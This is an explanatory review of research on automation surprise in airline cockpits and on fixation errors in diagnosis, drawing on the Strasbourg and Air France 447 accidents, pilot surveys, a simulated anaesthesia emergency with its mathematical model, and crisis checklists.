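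Crews who discover a mismatch usually discover it late. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, examined pilots' experience on ordinary flights with the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and works out how to fly it. They then ran an experiment on how well pilots understood the system and kept track of what it was doing. From this work and later simulator studies, surveys and incident reports, Woods and Sarter concluded that crews generally notice a mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the mode displays. They see the aircraft fly past the point where it should have started down, or climb through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be too little time to recover.

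Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the 2012 entries in a US database of voluntary safety reports and found 234 in which the automatic flight system had surprised airline pilots. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. In another 9%, the crew noticed unexpected control movements before the speed or position changed substantially.

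Most of these surprises happened at busy times. Arrival and approach accounted for 55% of them, and cruise for 13%. An action by the pilots set off the surprise in 140 of the 213 cases where the trigger could be identified. But in just over half of those 140, the pilots made the mistake while trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, much as the Air Inter captain had been following radar headings.

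These are percentages of reports, not of flights. They exclude surprises that pilots thought too minor to report and mismatches that nobody noticed. They also cannot show how often a mode display prevents a surprise, because a pilot who reads the display and corrects the mode in time has little to report.

### What pilots can explain

If gaps in pilots' mental models contribute to automation surprises, pilots should have trouble explaining those surprises. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested this with 202 airline pilots, 178 of whom returned usable questionnaires. Each pilot read three of five short accounts of automation behaving unexpectedly and gave as many possible reasons for the behavior as they could. The automation was working properly in every account.

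| What happened | Why | All the pilot's explanations acceptable | None acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flew through the radio beam leading to the runway | It met the beam at too sharp an angle for the autopilot's limits on turning | 83% | 9% |
| The aircraft kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | The autopilot was already in its levelling-off mode | 49% | 42% |
| The aircraft did not turn just after take-off | The autopilot does not accept turns below a certain height | 48% | 32% |
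| The aircraft did not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route | 29% | 58% |
| The aircraft missed a height limit during a programmed descent | The computer's calculation depended on data the pilot could not easily see | 21% | 61% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 appear to be the numbers of pilots reported in the results.

Pilots did best on the radio beam, where a pilot flying by hand would face the same difficulty. They did worse when they had to know a rule that exists only in the autopilot, and worst when the answer depended on how the flight computer stores and uses its data. Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding falls as automation becomes more complex. The results fit that conclusion, but there were only five events, and they differed in more than complexity.

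Neither rank, total flying hours, time in automated aircraft nor source of training predicted the quality of a pilot's answers, even though the captains averaged 10,854 flying hours and the first officers 2,418. This does not contradict the Commission's view that the Air Inter pilots were too new to the A320. With more hours, a pilot may become quicker to check a familiar display but still not understand why the computer dropped part of a route. Pilots also get poor feedback on such questions while flying, since they can switch the automation off, fix the problem and never learn the cause.

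The pilots in this study had no instruments to consult, and some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew, but they also had no aircraft to control while they thought. Nikolic and Sarter (2005), in *Beyond Automation Surprises*, observed pilots under more realistic pressure. Twelve Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight beside a co-pilot working with the researchers. Events during the flight tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation and disturbed the aircraft's path.

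The pilots seldom tried to diagnose a disturbance because they lacked the knowledge and the time. Poor feedback also delayed their discovery of problems, which made the problems worse. Overall, they still completed the flight successfully, so they must often have restored the flight path without finding out why it had gone wrong.

Correcting the flight path before finding the cause can be sensible, for the same reason that nuclear crews follow symptom-based procedures. Levelling off would have saved Air Inter Flight 148 whatever mode the autopilot was in. But the pilot has to respond to the right symptom, and its captain responded to the airspeed. A pilot who corrects the path without finding the cause may also leave the automation in a mode that causes the same problem again a few minutes later.

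### A lapse in the pilot or a breakdown between pilot and machine?

Researchers disagree about what an automation surprise is. On one view, the pilot trusts the automation too much, stops checking it and loses awareness of what it is doing. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed such a model in 2010, based on "complacency" and biased attention. On the other view, which Woods and Sarter share, the crew and the automation have failed to coordinate. Pilots are trying to make sense of a complicated machine that shows little of what it is doing, and surprise is the moment they realise their interpretation does not fit. Amy Rankin and colleagues developed this view into a model in 2016, using the same idea of frames as Klein's account.

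De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, compared the two models using a survey of 200 airline pilots, recruited mainly in the Netherlands. They asked the pilots to describe the last time they had thought something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 could recall one. They chose three questions on which they thought the models made different predictions.

| Question | Prediction if the pilot is complacent | Prediction if coordination breaks down | Answers |
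|---|---|---|---|
| Did the pilot trust the automation less afterwards? | Yes, perhaps much less | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change and 9% a large drop |
| Who discovered the problem? | An alarm or the other pilot | The pilot | 89% themselves, 7% an alarm, 5% the other pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor awareness | Poor knowledge of the system | 63% named a malfunction, among other causes |

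De Boer and Dekker conclude that all three results favour the second model. The result on trust is the clearest, although Parasuraman and Manzey had said only that a single contradictory experience may reduce trust considerably.

Of the pilots, 89% said they had discovered the problem themselves and 5% said a colleague had. These figures are hard to interpret. Airliners have two pilots, so if both are surprised and one finds the problem, the other should report that a colleague found it, and the two answers should be about equally common. Perhaps the colleagues were often not surprised, or perhaps pilots remember best the problems they solved themselves. De Boer and Dekker mention such a bias but consider it somewhat far-fetched. None of their pilots said that air traffic control had discovered the problem, but in Trippe and Mauro's incident reports controllers noticed it first, or at the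 same time as the crew, in 20% of cases.

The result on causes depends on how the researchers interpreted the word "malfunction". They argue that aircraft systems rarely break, so most of these pilots had probably misunderstood a system that was working normally. That is plausible, but nobody checked the events to confirm it. The researchers also compare percentages with different denominators. The 12% for too much trust is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots named, while the 63% is a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, too much trust comes to 21%. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots blamed the two about equally often.

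A survey like this also leaves out the most dangerous cases, because pilots can report only surprises that they noticed and survived. Of the reported events, 90% never put the aircraft in an undesired state. Complacency could be rare in these events and still be common in accidents where nobody notices the problem until too late. Dekker had also argued for years against "complacency" as an explanation, so the result would be more convincing if someone else repeated it.

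The findings on the Strasbourg accident support both explanations. The Commission thought the captain's use of the airbrakes showed almost total confidence that the autopilot was doing what he had asked. It also thought that the panel could easily cause confusion and that the displays gave the crew a poor chance of noticing it. It pointed out that some trust is unavoidable, since a pilot who trusted nothing would have to check everything continuously. The two explanations are compatible, because the same checks can be too few for a confusing display and adequate for a clear one. But they suggest different remedies. Telling pilots to pay more attention is weaker than improving the display, because a pilot cannot easily tell which of a hundred settings needs attention.

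### Clearer displays, better training and a ground warning

A month after the accident, the Commission approved a warning from the French aviation authority to airlines about confusing the two modes, as its *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* record. The authority asked airlines to check their procedures, documents and training. In another chapter of the report, *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the Commission said it could not rule out similar lapses by other crews, however well trained. It therefore asked for changes to the aircraft as well:

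- Show the descent setting in full, in ordinary units.
- Show the chosen value on the main flight display, next to the result.
- Make the symbols for the two pairs of modes easier to tell apart.
- Study ways of showing the aircraft's vertical path and the ground below it.

The window later changed to show "-3300", according to the FAA. This simple change removes one source of confusion. It helps even a pilot who knows the mode but enters a number from memory, though it helps less when the pilot does not know that the autopilot has changed modes. The Commission criticised all new airliners for indicating modes with small letters and numbers that pilots have to look at directly and decode.

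More than twenty years later, Trippe and Mauro still found that typical displays did not clearly show the path the automation would fly. They recommend displays that show the predicted path, so that a pilot can see a mistake before the aircraft has moved far. Near Strasbourg, a side view that included terrain could have shown the predicted path running into the mountain while the aircraft was still thousands of feet up.

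Airlines told Woods and Sarter that training courses covered a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what happens when it reaches or misses that target. Near Strasbourg, a pilot asked for the target would have answered either "an angle of 3.3 degrees" or "3,300 feet a minute", and anyone who said the second aloud would have realised it was abnormal. Mauro and colleagues have not tested whether such training reduces surprises. De Boer and Dekker describe a newer approach for the Airbus A350, in which pilots first practise flying by hand and then do the same tasks with increasing levels of automation. They also cite a US safety team's judgement that training alone cannot eliminate these errors.

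The Air Inter aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground, whether or not the pilots know which mode the autopilot is in. The United States began requiring these systems in the mid-1970s. According to the FAA, accidents in which US airliners flew into the ground under control fell from an average of 2.8 a year in the five years before 1975 to a total of three between 1979 and 1989. Changes to air traffic procedures may have contributed to the decline.

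About 95% of the world's large airliners had such a system by 1992, but France did not require it. French trials in the 1970s had produced many false alarms, and Air Inter had decided against fitting it. Manufacturers later improved the equipment, and by the time of the accident Air Inter had started buying it for its A320s but had not begun to install it.

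## Anaesthetists facing a simulated breathing emergency

An accident record shows how one crew went wrong, and the Halden experiment compared only five crews. A training simulator can put many people through the same emergency. For her dissertation, *Into the big muddy and out again*, Jenny Rudolph (2003) studied 39 doctors who each faced the same breathing problem in a fully staffed mock operating theatre. They were advanced trainees in anaesthesia from several teaching hospitals, and they had about 25 minutes, compared with 58 seconds for the pilots near Strasbourg. Rudolph wanted to understand why such doctors stick with a wrong diagnosis, and found that many of them failed in a different way.

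In the scenario, a doctor is called to take over the anaesthetic for a 29-year-old woman who urgently needs her appendix removed. A computer-controlled mannequin represents the patient, and a machine is breathing for her through a tube in her windpipe. The oxygen in her blood soon starts to fall. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could explain this, but each conflicts with some of the evidence. The true cause is mucus partly blocking the tube, which lets some air through but not enough to keep her alive. Treating any other cause brings no lasting improvement.

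Doctors can narrow down such a problem by elimination. PSNet, a US patient-safety website, advises them first to disconnect the machine and squeeze air in by hand from a bag. If the air is still hard to push in, the fault is in the tube or the patient's airways, and replacing the tube usually shows which. *On Reducing Fixation Errors* (Ortega and Nasrullah, 2019) describes a team that did not complete these checks on a healthy middle-aged man having oral surgery. The team decided that his airways had gone into spasm and did not consider that the tube might have kinked, and he died from lack of oxygen.

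### What the 39 trainees did

Rudolph recorded what the doctors said and did, reviewed the videos with them afterwards, and sorted the doctors into four groups. The figures in the table come from *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) and are averages except in the first two rows.

| | Stalled | Fixated | Moving between diagnoses | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
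| Resolved the breathing problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Different diagnoses considered | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Times they considered their favourite diagnosis | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The two stalled doctors could hardly come up with a diagnosis, so they took little action and learned little. The fixated doctors soon settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis. They briefly considered one or two others but kept returning to the first, often repeating the same treatment.

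The largest group jumped from one diagnosis to the next without testing any properly. Rudolph calls this "diagnostic vagabonding", after similar behaviour that the psychologist Dietrich Dörner had seen in public officials. It can look like the "everything but that" pattern of fixation, but an anaesthetist who does this may well think of the right diagnosis and then drop it.

The adaptive doctors worked through the standard steps for a diagnosis, ruled it out if the steps failed, and moved on. Morrison and colleagues report that nine doctors diagnosed the problem correctly but that only seven resolved it, so two may have identified the blockage without clearing it.

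The vagabonds failed even though they considered more diagnoses than the adaptive doctors did. They lacked follow-through. The standard procedures for the most popular diagnoses had about four steps, and the vagabonds typically completed one or two. Crews 1 and 2 in the Halden study failed in much the same way when they sent someone to take a sample and never asked for the result.

Rudolph sorted the doctors into groups by their behaviour in these same recordings, so the groups were bound to differ in that behaviour. The link between group and success is more informative, but it would be stronger if someone who did not know the outcomes had done the sorting. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the doctors were trainees facing one deliberately difficult case.

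### A race between diagnoses

Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll then asked whether one process could produce all four patterns. *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (2007) presents their mathematical model, in which a leading diagnosis competes with an alternative. Each has a plausibility between 0 and 1, representing how strongly the doctor believes in it. The leading diagnosis starts at 0.5 and the alternative at 0.

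1. **The doctor acts.** Working through the tests and treatments for the leading diagnosis takes time. In each minute the doctor gets through about an eighth of what remains, so after four minutes 39% is done.
2. **Action produces evidence.** The evidence starts level with the plausibility of the diagnosis and moves towards 1 if the diagnosis is right or 0 if it is wrong. Four minutes of work on a wrong diagnosis that started at 0.5 bring the evidence down to 0.30.
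3. **The doctor interprets the evidence.** The more plausible the diagnosis already seems, the less weight the evidence gets. Plausibility then moves towards the new assessment, at a rate of half the remaining gap per minute.
4. **An alternative gains ground.** In each minute its plausibility covers about a quarter of the remaining distance to 1. This slows down when the leading diagnosis is above 0.5, so evidence against the leading diagnosis helps the alternative indirectly.
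5. **The doctor switches.** Once the alternative is more plausible, it takes the lead. The doctor starts on its tests from the beginning, and a new alternative starts from 0.

The third step is the heart of the model:

new assessment = weight × evidence + (1 − weight) × 1

The 1 at the end stands for complete belief in the current diagnosis. A doctor who gives the evidence full weight adopts whatever it indicates, and one who gives it no weight becomes certain of being right. The weight depends on plausibility:

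weight = (1 − plausibility)^k

The number k measures how quickly a doctor discounts evidence as confidence grows. Evidence always gets full weight at k = 0, but at k = 1 a doctor who is 60% convinced gives it a weight of 40%.

These equations do not include the patient's condition. Falling oxygen limits how long a real doctor has, but in the model it neither hurries the doctor nor ends the attempt. The researchers followed each run for 25 minutes, about the length of the scenario.

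### How one change produces each pattern

In the main runs, the fourth diagnosis is right and all those before and after it are wrong. This follows the most common order among the trainees. Morrison and colleagues obtained three of the four patterns by changing only k.

Suppose that three doctors each give a wrong diagnosis a plausibility of 0.6, and that the evidence has fallen to 0.30:

| k | Weight on the evidence | New assessment | What happens to plausibility | Pattern in the full run |
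|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 87% | 0.39 | Falls quickly | Moving between diagnoses |
| 0.5 | 63% | 0.56 | Falls slowly | Adaptive |
| 1 | 40% | 0.72 | Rises | Fixated |

The third doctor becomes more convinced by evidence that should count against the first diagnosis, and keeps that diagnosis for the whole run. When k is 1, the formula never gives a new assessment lower than the current plausibility, whatever the evidence. This explains why, as Morrison and colleagues note, faster tests and a better supply of alternatives make no difference once the effect is very strong.

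The doctor with k = 0.5 gains a little confidence in the first diagnosis before much evidence has come in, then loses it. The alternative replaces the first diagnosis after about four minutes. The same happens with the second and third diagnoses, more slowly each time. When the fourth becomes the leading diagnosis, the evidence starts to support it, its plausibility rises, and the doctor completes the treatment.

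With k = 0.15, the doctor drops the wrong first diagnosis in under three minutes, but later drops the right one too. Evidence for the right diagnosis builds up at the pace of the tests, while the next alternative gains plausibility about twice as fast and overtakes it before the tests can confirm it.

This doctor can keep the right diagnosis by acting faster. The standard time constant for completing the steps is eight minutes, which gives the "eighth" in step 1. Shortening it to less than seven minutes was enough, with nothing else changed. The quicker the alternatives came to mind, the faster the doctor had to act. A doctor who is slow both to act and to think of alternatives stalls, but the researchers did not examine that pattern further because they had only two real examples.

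Early commitment helps because of this race. A right diagnosis has little evidence behind it at the start, because the doctor hasn't yet done the work that would produce any. A doctor who is somewhat more confident than the evidence justifies will pursue the diagnosis long enough to find out whether it is right. *From the Archives*, a later summary of the work, describes confirmation bias as helpful for this reason. It helps only in moderation, and only if the doctor uses the time to run tests that could prove the diagnosis wrong. The fixated trainees were strongly committed to their diagnosis, but they used the time to repeat a treatment.

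Morrison and colleagues conclude that teaching doctors to avoid fixation could turn some of them into vagabonds. They expect the risk to be greatest when the stakes are high, results are slow, many causes are plausible and the doctor is inexperienced. Most of those conditions applied to the trainees.

### What the model can and cannot support

Morrison and colleagues built the model to reproduce Rudolph's four patterns, so its success in doing so is not independent evidence for it. They chose the eight-minute figure because it gave about the right number of steps and diagnoses in 25 minutes. They used judgement to set the rates for updating beliefs and developing alternatives, with updating the fastest of the three processes and acting the slowest. The main results held when they moved the right diagnosis earlier or later in the order, or made the wrong diagnoses partly right. But they acknowledge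 that there are too few data, and too many other ways to model the problem, to say that their model is correct.

They also found a second cause of fixation. A fairly open-minded doctor will still keep a wrong diagnosis if alternatives come to mind too slowly. Such a doctor needs a suggestion, while one who discounts all contrary evidence may dismiss it. An observer could easily confuse these two kinds of doctor.

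Some of the model's simplifications favour the researchers' conclusion. A doctor in the model never returns to a diagnosis after dropping it, so one who rejects the right diagnosis cannot then succeed. Real vagabonds could go back, and on average they considered their favourite diagnosis more than five times. The model's fixated doctor never tries a second diagnosis, whereas real fixated doctors considered almost four on average. In the main runs, working on a wrong diagnosis also always ends up producing evidence against it, which does not happen in many accidents. At Kegworth, the shaking stopped after the pilots acted on a wrong diagnosis, which made it seem right.

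In *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009) presented the theory to management scholars as a general account of problem solving. Its most useful idea probably applies in other fields, since anyone who has to act to get evidence can abandon a diagnosis too early as well as too late. The exact thresholds, such as seven minutes, should not be taken as advice for a real operating theatre.

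### Saying it aloud and calling a colleague

Rudolph thought the trainees' failures had less to do with medical knowledge than with reflection and communication. Some of their ways of talking and testing shut out information that could have corrected them. With anaesthetists at Harvard Medical School, she developed a technique for reducing fixation and a course to teach it. She tested the technique, then revised the theory behind it and some of the measures. In her summary of the work, she does not claim that the technique improved results.

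Naming alternative diagnoses aloud is meant to let colleagues add what is missing or object. Saying "it could be asthma, a collapsed lung or the tube" would have helped a fixated trainee more than a vagabond, who was already considering six diagnoses. A vagabond would have gained more from also naming the next test and what result would rule a diagnosis out. Neither approach has good trial evidence.

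For the guide *Fixation bias in healthcare* (2023), experts from the French national health authority, Haute Autorité de Santé, analysed 76 incidents with real patients, reported by doctors from 13 specialties. Of these incidents, 8% ended in death and 29% in severe harm. In 19 of the 76, the doctor never escaped the fixation. In 54 of the other 57, someone else prompted the doctor to reconsider, usually another doctor on the team or someone new to the patient's care.

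That agrees with Woods's finding that people new to the situation noticed what nuclear crews missed, but the figures probably overstate the effect, because a doctor who notices a mistake early and alone may have nothing to report. The guide also uses "fixation" more broadly, for any case in which attention to a goal makes someone miss warning signs, such as an operation on the wrong side of a patient.

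An outsider may need to say very little to help someone discover a mistake. In one incident, a surgeon spent hours trying to fit a hip replacement, even as the patient's thigh bone fractured repeatedly. Three hours into the operation, the anaesthetist offered no diagnosis but pointed out the time and asked the surgeon to finish. The surgeon stopped, asked for an imaging check and discovered that the head of the implant was the wrong size.

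Haute Autorité de Santé also reports two surveys. In one, doctors who had escaped fixation mostly credited a colleague they had called or the team around them, but fewer than one in ten of those invited had replied. In the other, of orthopaedic surgeons, nobody acted in 40% of cases because the surgeon had not noticed the fixation at the time. Advice to call a colleague therefore doesn't help the doctors who most need it, because they don't know they are fixated. A team can partly solve this by agreeing in advance on a trigger for calling, such as a third failed attempt or ten minutes without improvement.

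Ortega and Nasrullah recommend not passing on an earlier conclusion to team members. A newcomer who hears "her oxygen is falling and two treatments have failed" is freer to suspect the breathing tube than one who hears "she has asthma and isn't responding."

### Crisis checklists

Checklists have the strongest trial evidence of these remedies. The surgeon Atul Gawande and his colleagues wrote them for 12 of the most common crises in operating theatres. In a pilot study described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, teams working from memory missed 24% of the critical steps. Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management* summarises a larger randomised trial, later published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seventeen teams worked through 106 simulated crises and missed 23% of the critical steps without a checklist and 6% with one.

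In *Simulation-based Assessment of the Management of Critical Events* (2017), even fully qualified anaesthetists completed only about 80% of the critical steps in simulated emergencies.

The trial measured whether teams carried out the right steps for crises such as a severe allergic reaction or a stopped heart, so it mostly provides evidence about execution errors, especially omissions. A checklist for severe allergic reactions is of little use to a team that thinks the patient has asthma, and an asthma checklist could make matters worse by helping the team treat the wrong condition more thoroughly.

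A checklist that starts from a reading, such as low oxygen, could help more with diagnosis, as symptom-based procedures do in nuclear plants. Its first lines might tell the doctor to squeeze air in by hand and, if that is difficult, to check or replace the tube. A trainee who followed these steps would have removed the mucus even while believing the patient had asthma. The list would also give ideas to someone who had run out of them and keep a vagabond on one line of tests until it was finished. These benefits are a reasonable inference from the model and the nuclear experience, but the trial did not test them on Rudolph's scenario. Checklists also take time to use, and Patient Safety Solutions points out that a fire during surgery spreads too fast for anyone to fetch one.

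### Why there may be no simple fix

Fioratou, Flin and Glavin (2010), in *No simple fix for fixation errors*, approached the problem through laboratory experiments on puzzles that people can solve only by dropping an assumption. Ortega and Nasrullah summarise the paper as arguing that knowledge and experience can themselves cause fixation. The experience that lets anaesthetists recognise asthma in seconds also makes asthma the first explanation they think of when the tube is blocked. Anaesthetists need that skill, so training should not try to remove this cause of error.

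Studies of experience are similarly mixed. *The response of anesthesia trainees to simulated critical incidents* (1989) found that experience helped, "but not in a simple fashion", and that people varied widely. *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992) tested ten trainees and twenty qualified anaesthetists on a computer simulation, and 63% made fixation errors.

Ortega and Nasrullah nevertheless call awareness the most important strategy. They want doctors to learn about fixation and practise escaping from it in simulators. Practice seems more promising than awareness. Schull, Ferris and colleagues (2001), in *Problems for clinical judgement*, reviewed emergency care and concluded that doctors can improve by encountering more emergencies during training. The evidence for awareness is limited. In 2023, Haute Autorité de Santé recommended raising awareness but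 acknowledged that, apart from training people to monitor their own thinking, few studies had tested whether such measures work in healthcare.

Researchers who test such training also need to choose their measures carefully. Cohen and his colleagues counted the alternatives that naval officers could name and treated a higher number as progress. That measure would have ranked the vagabonds first among Rudolph's groups, although none of them got the patient breathing properly. Counting the tests that doctors finished would have ranked the adaptive group first.

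## Air France 447 and experiments on surprise

Rudolph's trainees knew they were in a simulator and could expect something to go wrong. On the night of 1 June 2009, the crew of Air France Flight 447 had been flying uneventfully from Rio de Janeiro towards Paris for more than three and a half hours when their airspeed readings failed. Their Airbus A330 hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, and all 228 people on board died.

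France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012, after a search of nearly two years for the flight recorders. The report concluded that the pilots probably never understood that they had lost only their speed readings, and that they never realised the aircraft had then stalled. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. The air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, which loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

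### From lost airspeed to a stall

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes on Flight 447. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control then disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the set of rules the computers use to convert a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. In normal law, the computers stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall, but the form of alternate law that applied that night did not include this protection.

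The captain had just left the cockpit to rest. The copilot who was flying had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and the other copilot had 4,479. The times below are in Universal Time.

| Time | Since the disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet, and the pilot flying takes over and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
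| 2:10:36 | 31 seconds | The left speed display recovers; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 2:10:51 | 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 2:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, and within seconds the warning stops |
| 2:12:17 | About 2 min 12 s | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the warning soon starts again |
| 2:13:32 | 3 min 27 s | The pilot flying says they are about to reach 10,000 feet |
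| 2:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The recordings end |

The BEA finds the first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand. The loss of speed data had made the displayed altitude drop by about 330 feet, so the pilot may have been trying to regain height. He had wanted to climb before the failure, and the disconnection alarm had startled him. It is harder to explain why he kept the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, a rate it could reach at that altitude only by losing speed rapidly.

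The other copilot noticed the climb on the instruments and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. The other copilot probably thought the problem was being corrected and went back to looking for the fault. His advice was right, but he didn't set a target, such as an altitude or nose angle, that would have shown both men whether the correction had worked.

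When the stall warning began at 2:10:51, the pilot flying selected full thrust and raised the nose again. This resembles what pilots learn to do if the warning sounds just after take-off, when the engines have excess power. At 38,000 feet the engines had too little power for this to work, and within a minute the angle of attack had risen from about 6 degrees to more than 40. By then all three speed displays had started working again, but the aircraft had stalled, which was a much more serious problem than the one the pilots were trying to diagnose.

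### Why the warning did not change the picture

The stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall", sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and neither copilot mentioned it. The BEA could not establish whether they heard it and disbelieved it, which would be fixation, or never noticed it. In the second case they would have missed the evidence entirely, as the crew did in the crash near Strasbourg.

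There were reasons for both. The alarm for leaving the assigned altitude had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The stall warning had also sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected. In alternate law, turbulence can briefly trigger this warning when there is no real danger, and almost every crew that heard it in similar incidents on other flights thought it was irrelevant. The pilot flying may also have believed that an Airbus cannot stall, which is true only in normal law.

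Other evidence supported the wrong action. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the nose, had disappeared and come back in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Under the standard procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots switch the flight director off, but nobody started that procedure. The fault screen showed a series of messages about what had stopped working, but none identified airspeed as the cause. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum.

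That message may have encouraged the pilot flying to think they were going too fast. So could the shaking of the stalling wing, which his training material associated with both excessive speed and a stall. Fifty-one seconds after the warning began, he said "I have the impression we have speed", and pulled the thrust back to idle. The BEA thinks he was combining remedies for opposite problems, with full thrust for a stall and a raised nose for excessive speed.

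His stall training had done little to prepare him. The copilots had practised stalls in the simulator at low altitude, knowing that the warning was coming and how to respond. The BEA concluded that other crews with the same training could be expected to react to the first, brief warning as this crew did.

### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The stall warning depends on the measured angle of attack. The aircraft's computers treat that measurement as invalid when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, because an airliner in normal flight is never that slow. Flight 447 was falling with its nose up, so the air met the Pitot probes from below and the measured speed dropped under 60 knots. The computers then discarded the angle of attack and the warning stopped, although the stall had deepened.

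| Pilot's action | Angle of attack | Measured speed | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the nose, which is correct | Falls, but stays above 35 degrees | Becomes valid | Starts |
| Raises the nose, which is wrong | Rises | Falls below 60 knots | Stops |

At Kegworth, a wrong action had seemed to fix the problem. The same happened on Flight 447, where the correct action, lowering the nose, also seemed to cause a problem because it brought the stall warning back. The recordings show that at least twice the pilot flying responded to the returning warning by raising the nose, which silenced it. Nobody knows whether he noticed the connection, but a pilot who judged his actions by their results would have wrongly concluded that raising the nose helped.

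This design fault alone cannot explain the accident. The warning had worked properly during the 54 seconds when lowering the nose could most easily have saved the aircraft. The BEA judges that by about 2:12, only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered. It suggests there may be a case for keeping the stall warning available at all times and for adding a visual signal.

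The pilots also had no display of the angle of attack. They could have estimated it from other readings, because it is roughly the angle of the nose plus the angle at which the aircraft is descending. The last recorded forward speed was 107 knots, or about 10,800 feet a minute, and the rate of descent was about 10,900 feet a minute. An aircraft that falls as fast as it moves forward is descending at 45 degrees, and its nose was about 16 degrees above the horizon:

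16 + 45 = 61 degrees

This ignores the wind, but no plausible wind would bring the figure anywhere near the 6 degrees at which the warning had started. As with temperature and pressure at Three Mile Island, people could see the danger only by combining two readings. A plane's nose is normally raised in a climb and lowered in a rapid descent, so a raised nose during a rapid descent means a stall.

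### Why a newcomer did not help

Nothing the captain said showed that he had recognised the stall, although he seems to have been well placed to bring a fresh view. He had 10,988 flying hours, was senior to both copilots and had not taken part in their reasoning. Woods's simulator studies suggest that such a person has the best chance of noticing that a diagnosis is wrong.

The captain returned to the cockpit too late to see the climb or the loss of speed. The aircraft had been cruising at 35,000 feet when he left, and it was now close to that height but falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The BEA says he must have heard the stall warning as he approached the cockpit, but it stopped within seconds of his arrival and then sounded intermittently. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything". They did not mention a stall warning, which would have been the most useful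 thing to tell him.

At Three Mile Island, Brian Mehler could still check the readings that the crew had explained away. On Flight 447, the best evidence had been the stall warning, which had stopped. For the captain's fresh view to be useful, the copilots needed to tell him briefly what had happened, such as "we climbed 3,000 feet and the stall warning sounded for a minute". Such a summary is consistent with the advice in medicine not to pass on a diagnosis, because it consists of observations.

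He also returned only about 18 seconds before the point at which the BEA thinks recovery became doubtful, and the BEA suggests elsewhere that it was probably already too late when he came in. The case is therefore weak evidence against the value of a newcomer, but it shows that someone without the wrong assessment may also lack the evidence to form the right one.

### Startle, surprise and the search for a new frame

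The autopilot's disconnection both startled and surprised the copilots. The two reactions often occur together but have different causes. Inside Science, a science news service, points out that a clap of thunder during a storm can startle a pilot who was expecting it. A slowly developing fault can surprise a pilot without startling anyone.

Surprise seems to be much more common than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites a search of US safety reports from 1994 to 2013 that found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle. These reports were voluntary, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

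*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) combines both reactions in one model, using the idea of frames from Klein's account. A pilot is surprised when an observation conflicts with their current frame, and then has to adjust or replace the frame. If the event also looks like an immediate threat, the pilot is startled too, which adds stress. Stress draws attention to whatever is most conspicuous and occupies working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Both effects make it harder to look for other evidence and think of another explanation.

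Within 11 seconds, the copilots of Flight 447 had correctly identified the loss of speed readings. They did not connect it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, perhaps because it looked different from the version they had practised some months earlier. In the simulator, the readings had disagreed and no fault messages had appeared. During the flight, messages accumulated, and the BEA thinks the crew came to believe that they had a far more complicated failure.

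The model was built from earlier research and illustrated with accidents, so the fact that it fits this accident does not test it. Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, later tested parts of it by experiment. She misled people about which way an aircraft was tilting, then asked them to level it. They misread the artificial horizon, the display that shows the tilt, and moved the controls the wrong way. They reacted too quickly for stress to have overwhelmed them, so a wrong expectation was enough to produce the error. Some then took a considerable time to correct it.

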